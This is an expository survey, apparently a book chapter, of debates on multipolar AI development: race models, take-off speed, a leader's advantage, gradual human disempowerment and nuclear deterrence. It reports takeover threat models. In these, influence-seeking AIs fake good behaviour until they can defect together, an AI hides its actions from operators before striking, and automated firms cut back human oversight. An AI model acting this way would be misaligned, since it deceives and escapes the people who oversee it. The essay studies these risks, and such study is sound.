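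More enmity between teams raises the risk, unless the risk is already at its maximum or stays at zero. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the relative importance of capability (*μ*) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

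More surprisingly, ignorance about who is ahead is safest in every row, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has less reason to gamble. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This seems to count against openness about who is ahead, but the model does not cover letting rivals inspect each other's precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues called their model simple and suggested several refinements, such as uncertain information and levels of enmity that vary between teams. Its other assumptions matter at least as much. The model assumes that precautions only slow a team down, whereas a real developer may need them to make a product that works. It also assumes that nobody regulates the teams or punishes them for near misses, and that they choose their level of safety only once. Most importantly, it assumes that the first AI determines the outcome.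 If take-off is gradual and the second and third teams still matter, winning is worth less and teams have less reason to take risks. Because the model depends on these assumptions, its percentages are not forecasts.

The model is also about many builders, so it cannot show that many finished AIs would be dangerous together. It counts against a rush to build the Sysop first, however good the builder's intentions. In all three versions the most capable team wins at equilibrium, and it would still win if every team chose complete safety, so racing creates all of the risk without changing who wins. An agreement to keep precautions high would avoid that risk, but each trailing team would have a reason to break it, so the teams would need a way to check that the others were complying. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, all of which take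 time that a fast take-off might not leave.

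## Gradual take-off and the size of the leader's advantage

In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the first AI to finish decides everyone's future. Paul Christiano disagreed with this picture. He argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, people will have AIs that are merely very powerful, and the world will already be in upheaval because of them. A leader would then face rivals whose AIs are only a little worse than its own.

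### Four years before one

Christiano proposed measuring the speed of take-off by the growth of world output. A take-off is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for historical precedents, also quotes a version in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require 19 per cent a year.

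The word "slow" can mislead. Bostrom used it for take-offs of decades or centuries, while a transition that passes Christiano's test could be over in five years. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple economy in which AIs can do any job that people do, so that world output is the sum of what each group produces. Suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output triples every year:

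| Year | AI output | World output | Growth since the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the first four years, and would fully double if human output grew by just 1 per cent a year. This economy therefore passes the test for a slow take-off, even though its growth rises from 2 per cent to 100 per cent in four years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AIs still produced only an eighth as much as people. The four years before it would look almost normal, so the take-off would count as fast.

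Christiano expected a slow take-off because people usually build a worse version of a technology first, and the worse version is usually worth nearly as much. If a certain sum would pay for an AI that could take over the world, half that sum would probably have paid for one that could transform the world six months earlier, and an investor would have wanted those six months of profit. He similarly argued that before any AI is great at improving itself, one that is mediocre at it will already have sped up progress.

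Christiano accepted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He thought the best argument against him was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, since a modest change in the brain was enough to let humans reach the Moon. He answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so he expected usefulness to rise steadily.

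If he was right about speed, a world of several powers is more likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected commercial developers to license copies of their AI widely, and a slow take-off would give competitors time to catch up. They were unsure whether this would be good overall, but it would keep the balance of power closer to the present one for a while. The world would also depend less on any single AI that behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop behaving well.

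### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in an online chat. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at about its usual rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone, and he denied that his view implied growth of 3,000 per cent a year at any point.

One of his reasons was regulation. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but then wait a year or more for permission to sell it. An AI that cut the day to an hour would not help much, and governments that forbid people to build houses would also forbid AIs to build them. So AI could become very capable without much effect on output, until one was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Christiano replied that it was unlikely that every country would refuse, so plenty of factories, solar panels, robots and data centres could still be built somewhere.

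They also disagreed about whether small improvements in design produce small improvements in effect. Yudkowsky returned to his example of a uranium pile, where almost identical designs can have multipliers of 0.999 and 1.001 and completely different results. Christiano thought that if one AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI from some years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have taken off first.

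Yudkowsky's historical examples were inventions from the edge of a large field. The world spent heavily on travelling machines before 1903, but hardly any of the money went towards work like the Wright brothers'. DeepMind beat the best human Go players with a small team while other companies were spending billions on other kinds of software. Christiano thought that sudden advances like these happen when a large laboratory enters a field where only a few individuals had worked. He expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars on AI by the critical period, which would leave few cheap discoveries for an outsider to make.

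It was hard to turn any of this into a bet. Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually, with revenue roughly doubling every year. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if they stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. Christiano complained that someone whose view allows almost anything before the end should not claim credit when events surprise other people. The complaint is fair, although a theory can be right about the end without predicting much about the years before it.

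Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed, and Christiano (2022) published the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. If the chances were exactly 8 and 16 per cent, a gold medal would double the weight an observer gives Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. If no AI won gold, the weight would shift towards Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a fast take-off from 30 to 50 per cent.

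Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced systems that had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete. The result was also a smaller leap than it looked, because Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at less than 4 per cent, and neither system solved it.

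Christiano's second test has gone better for him. In 2023 he pointed out that a fast take-off requires general AI systems to have only a small economic effect beforehand, somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. If someone considers each of the six factors of ten in that range equally likely, reaching $1 billion rules out a third of the possibilities and raises the odds of a slow take-off by half. Reaching $100 billion would triple the original odds. Revenue has since grown far beyond the roughly $1 billion he estimated for 2023. One critic replied that believing in fast take-off implies nothing about revenue, because the systems earning the money may not be the kind that takes off. Christiano answered that the critic must still expect those systems to stop somewhere short of transforming the world, and should say where.

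### Kokotajlo's reply

Even if Christiano was right about the economy, the world might not stay divided among several powers. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to take over the world.

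He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 90 per cent of games. He estimated that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the whole world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had steamships with iron hulls. He concluded that several times in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. If history runs ten times faster, thirty years of change will take three years, and if it runs a hundred times faster, they will take about four months.

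The usual objection was that no project can invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it doesn't have to, because it can use everyone else's published ideas and keep its own secret. Suppose that each year the world publishes 500 ideas, the leading project finds 12 and keeps them secret, and its nearest rival does the same with 10. After five years the leader can use 2,560 ideas and the rival 2,550. The leader has produced little more than 2 per cent of the ideas, but it can use more of them than anyone else. Its lead over the rival is only ten ideas, though, and Kokotajlo relied on faster self-improvement to widen it.

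Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the take-off. Investors or a government would cover their costs, as Google's parent company had covered DeepMind's losses, and there would be only a few years in which secrets could leak. Britain failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but secrets leak more easily from a whole economy than from one laboratory. Rivals could form a coalition and share their research with each other but not with the leader. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than an ordinary trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He also noted that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage, although if it were very broad, its success would hardly amount to conquest.

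### What a four-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo's argument depends on how a lead in time turns into a lead in ability. If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(*L*/*d*).

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
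| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower when capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable when it doubles every month. So even if the follower stays four months behind, the capability gap widens as progress speeds up.

But the follower may not stay four months behind. Kokotajlo later concluded that he had made a mistake on this point and withdrew the argument in its original form. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 new ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If progress then becomes ten times as fast for everyone, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and needs less than four months to gain those 30. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

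He compared the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. The same happens if each project relies on its own discoveries. If nine-tenths of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks. In the formula, when progress becomes four times as fast, *d* falls from four months to one. If both projects work in secret, *L* stays at four months and the ratio rises to 16. If nearly all progress is public, *L* also falls to one month and the ratio stays at 2.

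The leader's advantage therefore depends on how much of the progress happens in private. Kokotajlo still thought that a firm doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably have a large enough advantage. Christiano agreed that a major state might pull ahead and win a war easily, and could do so in less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company that can take control of the United States government by lobbying and persuasion need not fight it.

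### From capability to military power

A sixteenfold lead in capability doesn't make an army sixteen times as strong, and the leader may also be small. A firm with 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power and software sixteen times as efficient as everyone else's could do as much AI work as 16 per cent of that computing power running ordinary software. Since the other 99 per cent would still be running, the firm would do about 14 per cent of all AI work. To match everyone else combined, its software would have to be 99 times as efficient as theirs, a lead of almost seven doublings.

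A project with better software must also turn it into weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" separately from the growth of AI itself. An AI might design a better missile in an afternoon, but someone must still test it, obtain the materials and build a few thousand. Rivals' existing weapons would still be useful in the meantime. The same delays weaken Kokotajlo's comparison with 1910, because the Germany of 1939 had thirty more years of factories and aircraft as well as ideas. A project that is thirty years ahead only in ideas would still have to build the factories and weapons, and its rivals would see it doing so.

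The ratio can also understate the danger. In Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators does nothing suspicious, because it would be caught, but an AI that can hide all of them strikes. The two differ little in ability and might be only hours apart. Similarly, an attacker who gets past nine of the ten defences around a rival's command network may achieve nothing, but may win at once after getting past the tenth. So a lead by a factor of 2 might be decisive in a field with such a threshold, while a factor of 100 might not be where the follower needs only to survive and hit back.

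### Research that speeds up research

The doubling time in the formula could fall quickly if AIs did the research. Tom Davidson modelled this in detail in 2023, using a framework centred on computing power. In the acknowledgements of his *Takeoff speeds report*, he credits Carl Shulman, Hanson's critic in the 2008 debate, with many of the core ideas, and thanks Yudkowsky, Christiano and Kokotajlo for comments. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his main prediction as about three years from AIs that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AIs that can do all of them, and then clearly superhuman AIs within another year. The same article compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is lethal even though the slope is continuous.

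On that schedule, if the share of jobs AI can do rises steadily, the AI of a project four months behind could do about 91 per cent of jobs when the leader's reached 100. If the remaining 9 per cent of that project's research still needs people working at their old pace, its research can go at most eleven times as fast as before, a limit the leader no longer has.

Whether the acceleration sustains itself depends mainly on one number, which puts a value on the recalcitrance in Bostrom's take-off equation. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful AI work a given computer can do. Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research they do in a month, but the next doubling also needs more research than the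 last. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r* − 1).

Each doubling of software efficiency is quicker than the one before if *r* is above 1, and slower if *r* is below 1. In the second case the explosion dies out, even though no human is holding it back. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months and that a rival goes through the same process four months later. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

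| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Leader's advantage over the rival at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 341 years | none to speak of |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8.2 years | 1.15 times |
| 1 | as long as the last | 3.3 years | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 2.1 years | 6 times |
| 2 | 29% less time | 13 months | about 110 times |

In these illustrations, as *r* rises from 0.8 to 2, the advantage from the same four-month lead grows from almost nothing to a factor of more than a hundred. A researcher could estimate *r* from the past by comparing the growth in research effort with the fall in the computing needed for a given result. But the past may be a poor guide, because the easiest improvements may be gone by the time AIs take over the research, and because *r* would eventually have to fall as programs approached physical limits.

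The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, and experiments need computers, so a million AI researchers would still have to wait for the same chips. If thinking and computing matter equally, doubling the thinking on the same hardware produces only 41 per cent more research, and the speed-up sustains itself only if *r* is above 2. At an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 26 per cent longer than the last, instead of 11 per cent less time, as it would without the bottleneck.

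Defenders of a rapid take-off can answer that better software lets many experiments use less computing power, that good researchers waste fewer experiments, and that the stock of chips will keep growing. But the bottleneck remains if the experiments that matter are the largest ones, since a laboratory can run only a few of those at a time. A bottleneck in chips would also shift the advantage to whoever had the most computers, which rivals can count more easily than secret ideas.

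80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* nevertheless says that a feedback loop could produce three to five years of algorithmic progress in under one, and take AI from near human level to far beyond it within months. A project that stayed four months ahead during such a year would have a lead worth at least 12 to 20 months of progress at the old rate. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have said they plan to start this loop.

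### Evidence on the loop and the lead

The share of a laboratory's research that AIs do is a poor guide to how fast the research goes. An AI that did a quarter of the work instantly would speed up the whole by only a third, because people would still do the rest at their old pace. The gain would be smaller if people used much of the saved time to check the AI's work.

Knowing the share would not be enough to work out *r* either. A company could hand all its research to AIs and still find that each improvement took longer than the last. To show that the loop sustains itself, the company would have to show that progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips.

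Evidence about the size of the leader's advantage is also hard to interpret. Google and OpenAI reached the same Olympiad score in the same summer, which suggests a close race, as Christiano would expect. But five of the problems were within reach of existing AI and the sixth was far beyond it, so two systems of quite different ability could have scored the same.

Both of those systems were also experimental when the companies announced them, so a comparison of only the products on sale that month would have missed them. A firm has a reason to delay releasing its best model if it wants to keep its methods secret or can use the model to build the next one. If the leading companies do go quiet as Kokotajlo expected, their public models could stay close together while the gap between their private ones grew.

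## How people could lose control without a war or a conqueror

Christiano doubted that a company could conquer everyone else, but *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could still lose control of their future after AI had spread through the whole economy. Neither requires anyone to plan an attack. Over the next six years, other writers developed the idea, and the worry about a multipolar world shifted from armed aggression to firms and governments handing over their decisions to machines one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

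### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano began with the difference between what people want and what they can quickly measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether he decided well. Machine learning works by trial and error against a score, so Christiano expected it to make people much better at persuading Bob and only slightly better at helping him decide.

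The same gap appears wherever an institution relies on a number to measure success. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. A company can raise its profits by improving its products or by manipulating its customers and regulators. An investor's wealth may grow on paper while his advisers mislead him into thinking his money is having an effect.

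At first people notice flaws in their measures and choose better ones. The police might survey households instead of counting reports. But as the systems grow more complicated, people need AI to check them, and they have to train that AI against a score too. Christiano doubted there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong, since most people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

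### Systems that fail together

The other danger Christiano described is that training may produce AIs that want influence for its own sake. Such an AI would get good scores, because good work would earn it more responsibility. He did not know how often this would happen, but thought it very plausible unless developers found a way to prevent it. Rewarding good behaviour with more power would not solve the problem, because an influence-seeker would fake good behaviour, as Bostrom's superintelligence does while it is weak.

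While society works normally, an automated company that steals the money it controls will probably lose everything, so other AIs that seek influence keep doing their jobs. This changes once people depend on so many AIs that they could not recover if a large number failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might then set off a few failures. Each failure adds to the confusion and makes it less likely that anyone can punish the next one, so more AIs have a reason to stop cooperating, even without a common plan or any communication between them. The change could also be quiet, and generals might find one day that the automated army ignores their orders.

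Christiano argued that both dangers would arise if developers failed at *alignment*, which here means making an AI that tries to do what its user intends. He assumed a fairly gradual take-off. In a fast one, he expected the same problems to appear inside a single laboratory before AI had spread across the world. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would eventually be unable to reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want them to.

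### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted to show that humanity could die out without any one person, company or machine being the main cause. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story of a "production web", a network of automated companies that gradually stops needing people.

| Stage | What happens | Why nobody stops it |
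|---|---|---|
| Management | Companies buy software that recommends decisions and later manages the staff directly. | Companies that keep human managers fall behind. |
| Trade | Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with each other until they need nothing from outside. | They make deals faster with each other than with people. |
| Staff | One company builds software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines replace the workers at most companies in the web. | The workers get generous retirement packages. |
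| Money | The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies. | Regulators lose the paper trail, and courts that look for harm to consumers find only cheap goods. |
| Dependence | Board members cannot tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. | By the time everyone is sure, the factories are well defended and people need them to live. |
| Depletion | Industry uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. | People no longer have any means of stopping it. |

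Critch then changed the details to show how little they matter. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries copy them or lose importance. By then a government could shut down the web of companies only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who depend on them.

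Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. His example was a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and he hurries to catch up. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to change his alone. Critch thought the production web might be similar. Fixing or closing one company would then achieve little unless people also reduced the pressure on all the companies.

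### Would obedient AIs prevent it?

Critch thought that aligning each AI with its owner would not be enough. In the discussion after his post, he imagined a company run by an AI that regularly meets with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The board notices that the meetings make the company slower than its rivals and asks for fewer. The AI may warn that it will then make more decisions the board would dislike, but it does as it is told. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop.

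Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep their meetings, and 8 if neither does, because unsupervised machines waste part of what they make. If only one company drops its meetings, it earns 12 and its rival earns 5. Each company therefore earns more by dropping its meetings, whatever its rival does. An AI that cared only about its owner's profits would recommend dropping them, and if both companies followed that advice, each would earn 8 instead of 10.

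Christiano replied that an AI which pleases its board with each decision but drifts away from what the board really wants is a standard case of a misaligned AI. He agreed that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal, but argued that it does not explain why the proceeds never reach the shareholders, or why machines that work for people would let the oxygen run out.

Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost too little to matter in the competition. If most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income and one reinvests only 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs, then by his quick estimate that owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If every investment earns the same return, the fall is nearer a third.

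Critch answered that no AI will be perfectly aligned, and that small faults add up. If an AI makes the right decision 99.99 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets a million decisions right is 0.9999^1,000,000, which is practically zero. But very few business decisions are fatal, and people can correct many mistakes. Christiano's argument about extinction is stronger, since an AI that served its owner even moderately well would notice that the owner could no longer breathe. Critch's example of the board is more convincing as an account of how people lose influence, because it requires only that owners prefer speed to control.

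### Economy, culture and state

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues turned this concern into a general theory. They argued that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. The systems also need human work and thought to run, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. People have always had this second kind of influence, so it is easy to overlook.

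Companies in the United States need people both as workers and as customers. Wages make up about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If wages disappeared, as in Bostrom's account, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Even people who grew richer through shares or state payments would have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse case, automated companies outbid people for land and energy, and people cannot afford to live even though output is enormous. Kulveit and colleagues also illustrate a model in which wages rise and then fall, as in Hanson's, and collapse before machines have taken over every task.

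Culture has depended on human minds to carry its ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them. If AIs write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea may no longer need human followers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

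States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him, and they may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expected taxes on AI profits to make governments less dependent on their citizens in a similar way, and expected automated police and soldiers to remove the chance that somebody refuses an order.

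They doubted that these systems would keep each other in check, because influence can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes. Some fixes also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then rely for their living on a state that no longer depends on their work. Giving citizens more direct control over the state to balance this would also give more control over it to whoever shapes culture.

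People could gradually lose control even if no AI disobeyed anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. A government that waits for an obvious emergency may therefore act too late.

### The 2001 argument without an aggressor

These accounts keep a central idea from Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, that one party's good behaviour is not enough to make it safe. He argued that a peaceful civilisation was still in danger from a hostile one. In the later accounts, a company that keeps its human managers loses its customers, and a country that limits AI loses wealth and military strength. These accounts don't require a hostile actor or a superintelligence built in a week. A slower take-off even suits them, because AI needs time to spread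 through ordinary institutions.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, pointed out that chimpanzees have no power in the world even though no single human or institution rules it. Many competing AIs could leave people as powerless as chimpanzees are now. He called the human position "tenuous" if almost all of the most capable AIs seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and if those AIs drive most scientific and economic growth. He did not assume a fast take-off. He first estimated the chance that misaligned AIs would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, then raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

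Carlsmith also thought that more developers would mean more risk, because some would be careless or overconfident even if most were not. He added that this need not lead to disaster. Drug companies also race to be first, but regulation and the threat of lawsuits seem to have kept their standards from collapsing.

The Sysop, the remedy proposed in 2001, is poorly suited to these dangers. It was supposed to stop its inhabitants from coercing one another, but for most of Critch's story people willingly buy cheap goods, accept generous pensions and delegate their work. A Sysop that prevented only violence would allow all of this. To stop it, a central authority would have to limit what companies and states may hand over to machines, much as Bostrom's singleton would tax the most efficient minds. If that authority were a superhuman AI, people would have given up control all at once instead of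 gradually.

### Warnings, taxes and slow adoption

One reply is that people would have their own AI advisers. In the 2021 discussion, Shulman argued that AIs honest and helpful enough not to hide a coming extinction from their users would tell governments and companies where events were heading. The leaders would want to survive, and only a few of them would have to agree. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China had more than $14 trillion. Such powers could force smaller competitors to slow down and still stay ahead of them. In the example of the two companies, the advisers would negotiate a binding agreement to keep the meetings, and both companies would earn 10.

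Critch expected the decisive changes to be too small to bring the leaders together. A more ruthless business culture might develop in one country and make it slightly richer each year. By the time its rival felt threatened, the first country's leaders might be too weak to restrain that culture, and the rival would copy it. In 2021 he put the chance that such a race would end in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by one power at around 3 per cent at most. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as giving, by 2024, a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

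Kulveit and colleagues accept part of Shulman's reply, listing AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests among the measures worth developing. But an adviser's warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. Carlsmith compared the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions still have not stopped. As examples of restraint, he noted that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that states have largely avoided human cloning. AI advisers might make agreements easier to reach and police if developers can make them honest, but Christiano's account begins with developers failing to do so.

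Governments can also tax AI companies, require human approval for important decisions or forbid AIs to own property. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to work mainly as stopgaps. The more a rule reduces profits, the harder companies will try to get round it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may end up with the strongest economies. This is plausible, but it does not show that the rules must fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can receive a large income from something other than its citizens' work and still answer to them.

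Owning shares may not be enough to keep people in control. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who noted that the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Hanson had relied on property and law to protect people who could no longer compete. The aristocrats' experience suggests that the law can protect owners' wealth while their influence declines.

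Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that they do not expect a fast take-off. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of adopting those products and reorganising work around them. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

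If so, legislators have decades to respond. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, the essay's case against aggressive AI safety laws does not extend to laws about present harms such as job losses. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor added that the resilience they had recommended as protection against catastrophes also matters for more diffuse risks.

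Slow adoption is a good objection to the claim that people will lose everything within a few years, but a weaker one to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which allows the process to be slow. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, interprets Narayanan as expecting AIs that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and asks why anyone would call this normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately did not describe what would follow their own scenario, so they have not explained why people would keep control once machines could also do the controlling.

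More recently, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questioned whether AI would keep improving in a society that was falling apart. It argues that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. That assumption needs support. People without wages buy less, so the companies that pay for new data centres could lose their customers, and unrest could close the data centres or cut off their electricity. Critch would answer that the companies in his scenario mostly sell to one another by that stage. But for many years before then, they would need human customers, workers and governments that could still interrupt them.

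### Evidence that could separate the two sides

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including the share of output that goes to AIs, the amount of money AIs spend without supervision and the proportion of major company decisions they make. Fast growth and wider use of AI would not settle the debate, because both sides can expect them. Several good years for workers would not settle it either, since wages may rise before they collapse.

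Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to remain a normal and growing part of work, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect it to put companies at a serious disadvantage. Researchers could test these predictions in an industry where AI can already do the whole job, by comparing companies that require human approval for large decisions with companies that don't. If the companies that require approval lose 1 per cent of their market share each year, they take 69 years to lose half of it, which leaves plenty of time for new laws, but at 20 per cent a year they lose half in just over three years.

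A country could also require human approval at every company. If the rule lasted and business did not move abroad, this would count against Critch's claim that stricter countries must give way. Shulman's view would gain support if AIs warned their owners even when the warning made the owners lose money, and if rivals then agreed to slow down and kept the agreement for years.

The claim about states is that governments will listen less to voters once they no longer need voters' taxes and labour. If citizens kept winning expensive concessions from such governments, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about one of their main mechanisms. This claim is harder to test in time, because most governments will need human taxpayers and soldiers until late in the process, and by the time they don't, voters may have little power left to correct a mistake.

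## Deterrence between armed rivals, from nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear age is the nearest thing to a test of Yudkowsky's world of armed, human-level powers. The United States has had a nuclear rival since 1949, and nine states now have the bomb. People of ordinary ability run all nine, no higher authority keeps the peace among them, and no defence has ever been able to stop a large missile attack. The comparison is limited because nine is a small number of powers, and each needed years and a large industry to build its arsenal, whereas the self-copying factories of the 2001 argument would need days.

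### Russell's forecast

Around 1950 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in his essay *The Future of Mankind* that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in one of three ways. Human life would be over, civilisation would have collapsed after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would hold all the major weapons. He expected the Soviet Union and the West to go on quarrelling until the Soviets had a large stock of atomic bombs, and then to fight. Like Yudkowsky fifty years later, he preferred a single authority. In the late 1940s he had been willing to see the West threaten the Soviet Union with war to get one.

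None of the three happened. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at around 70,000 in the 1980s, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

Readers of the forum LessWrong argued in 2026 about how wrong Russell's forecast was. One defended him by saying that technology had slowed in a way he didn't foresee. Russell, born in 1872, had watched technology speed up all his life and expected that to continue, but in 2000 the hydrogen bomb was still the most powerful weapon and nobody had a reliable defence against long-range missiles. Another reader replied that Russell expected war as soon as the Soviets had enough atomic bombs, even without further inventions, so the slowdown doesn't explain his error. A third suggested that American dominance in 2000 loosely fit his prediction of a single government. That stretches the forecast too far, because Russell meant a monopoly and Russia still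 had thousands of warheads.

### Why nobody used the bombs

The usual explanation is that a victim could always hit back. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. About ten would survive, enough to destroy ten cities. The chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Strategists call forces that can survive such an attack a *secure second strike*. Submarines provide the best one because an attacker cannot find them all.

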